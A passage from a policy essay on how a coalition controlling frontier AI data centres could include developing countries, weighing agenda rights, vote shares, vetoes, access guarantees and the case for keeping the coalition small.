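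Power over the agenda is harder to arrange. G20 members got it mostly by hosting, but a coalition with permanent data centres might have no rotating host, so newcomers would need another way to raise subjects. Forethought's draft treaty lists the decisions that need a two-thirds vote but does not specify who can propose them. The founders could let any three members put a proposal to a vote, and commit to answering it in public. They would give up little control, since they could still reject the proposal, but they could no longer keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

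A right to propose is not much use to a member without people who understand the subject. The AU was already short of specialists for the G20, and safety tests of frontier models are harder to judge than a draft communiqué. A member that votes on releasing a model needs to see the test results and have its own specialist to interpret them. Bioni and colleagues recommend joint research posts and short exchanges, partly so that countries can audit AI systems independently. Creating posts inside the coalition for new members' specialists would cost the founders very little compared with chips. However, the founders would have to trust more people with sensitive information, so here the risk of leaks does count against inclusion.

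South Africa's exclusion in 2026 is a good reason to put members' right to stay in writing. In an AI coalition, that right would have to cover access to the data centres as well as attendance at meetings, because the country hosting them could cut a member off without barring it from a meeting. Forethought's proposal addresses this danger for the founders. Because half the computing power would be in the United States, all nine founders would have switches that could shut the data centres down. Later members would have no switches, and the founders' 67 per cent could also strip a non-member of its good standing.

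Bioni and colleagues propose binding access rights and clauses guaranteeing continuity of service. A coalition could offer these to new members with conditions, since it has to be able to remove a member that leaks a model. The rules could name the grounds for removal, require a vote of the other members, and allow immediate suspension only for a security breach. The host could then no longer exclude a member over a quarrel about protocol.

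Most countries would probably remain outside even a fairly wide coalition. The Global Governance Group's dealings with the G20 suggest that regular consultation keeps outsiders talking to a group but rarely changes its decisions. Requiring the coalition to answer outsiders' proposals in writing would be a small improvement. The UN's panel and dialogue on AI could provide a forum for these exchanges, and *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) calls for the equitable inclusion of the Global South in such processes. Outsiders could also turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has ten African founding members, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

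### Five new members, with and without a veto

Suppose a coalition that needs 85 per cent of the votes for its main decisions, the same threshold as the IMF's voting reform, admits five developing countries. If each gets 2 per cent of the votes, the old members keep 90 per cent and can pass anything without them. If each gets 4 per cent, the newcomers have 20 per cent and can together block a decision. The coalition could truthfully announce in both cases that it had included five developing countries, so the announcement would not show whether they had enough votes to block anything.

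The newcomers can veto a decision in the second case only if at least four of the five vote together, because four have 16 per cent of the votes and three have only 12. The old members start with 80 per cent, so they need just two newcomers to reach 88. They could offer extra chips to the two that ask for the least and ignore the other three. In either case, a founder with more than 15 per cent, such as the United States at the IMF, can block whatever the newcomers propose.

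The three views of the G20 predict different reactions:

| View | 2 per cent each | 4 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Wider membership wins wider acceptance | The newcomers accept decisions more readily because they took part | Acceptance rises further |
| Widening adds voices but leaves power where it was | The newcomers sign but keep looking for another forum | Acceptance rises only if they win something the founders opposed, and the founders may move key decisions elsewhere |
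| Results and fair treatment matter more than seats | Little changes unless the coalition delivers and shares fairly | Acceptance rises a little if the coalition looks fairer, and falls if vetoes delay results |

The evidence suggests a moderate difference between the two cases. Custer and colleagues' experiment suggests that officials would value the larger share more, while the public, judging by McDowell and colleagues' work, might like 2 per cent as much as 4. But a veto can protect a country from terms it dislikes without getting it the terms it wants. In the tax talks, developing states had a formal say under a consensus rule and still took the subject elsewhere.

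Newcomers might therefore do better with real power over a few subjects than with a small share of power over everything. Forethought describes the core of its plan as giving countries other than the United States meaningful influence over a small number of decisions, and the founders could do the same for later members. For example, cutting off a country's access or changing how members share benefits could require the consent of three of the five newcomers as well as 85 per cent of the votes. Even with 2 per cent of the votes each, the newcomers could then together block the decisions that mattered most to them, and the coalition could still respond quickly to a stolen model.

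### The case for staying small

The best case for a small coalition starts with how few countries have the technology. Belfield writes that companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of advanced chips, so an agreement to control those chips needs only a few governments to participate actively. A group of that size can keep secrets better and decide faster. It can give outsiders medicines, models and training without giving them an equal say, which was the quality that mattered least in Dellmuth and colleagues' experiment. Most outsiders could not build a rival even if they resented the arrangement.

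A wide group may also agree on less. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a trade-off in which clubs give up breadth for cohesion, while the widest coalitions accept minimal shared norms. The AI summits support this only weakly, since newcomers don't seem to have been the main reason the summit texts weakened. Delay is a more serious worry, because while governments negotiate over seats, companies go on training stronger models without any coalition to restrain them.

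Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied to Amodei that the risks cross a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever side their government was on. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which may be outside the countries that already trust one another. Ryan also argues that those who must follow the rules should help write them, and that developing countries are among the most exposed because many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences.

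The argument about inspection is strong, but it supports giving inspectors access more directly than it supports giving countries votes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections without any say over other countries' arsenals. But critics have long objected that the treaty allows some states a dangerous capability and forbids it to others, and Belfield expects the same complaint about limits on chips. Some campaigners in developing countries already see AI this way. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes a July 2026 statement to the UN dialogue that AI innovation has consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development".

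A better argument against staying small is that outsiders may not believe the coalition's promises. The case for staying small assumes that they will settle for benefits without votes, but if the founders alone control access, they can withdraw it, as the United States did in June. A government that expects this has good reason to keep a Chinese model as a fallback, host another country's data centre or join a rival organisation, which are the things a small coalition most needs to prevent. Giving recipients a vote on any decision to withdraw their access would make the promise more believable without letting them into the laboratory.

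Ryan's own plan would take longer. It includes a UN process on verification and a body with authority beyond any one coalition, which could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. The United States voted against appointing even the UN's advisory panel, so it is unlikely to accept such a body soon. A small coalition could begin work while the wider talks continued, but its founders would need to set in advance when and how others could join, because temporary arrangements can become permanent, as the G20 leaders' emergency meetings did.
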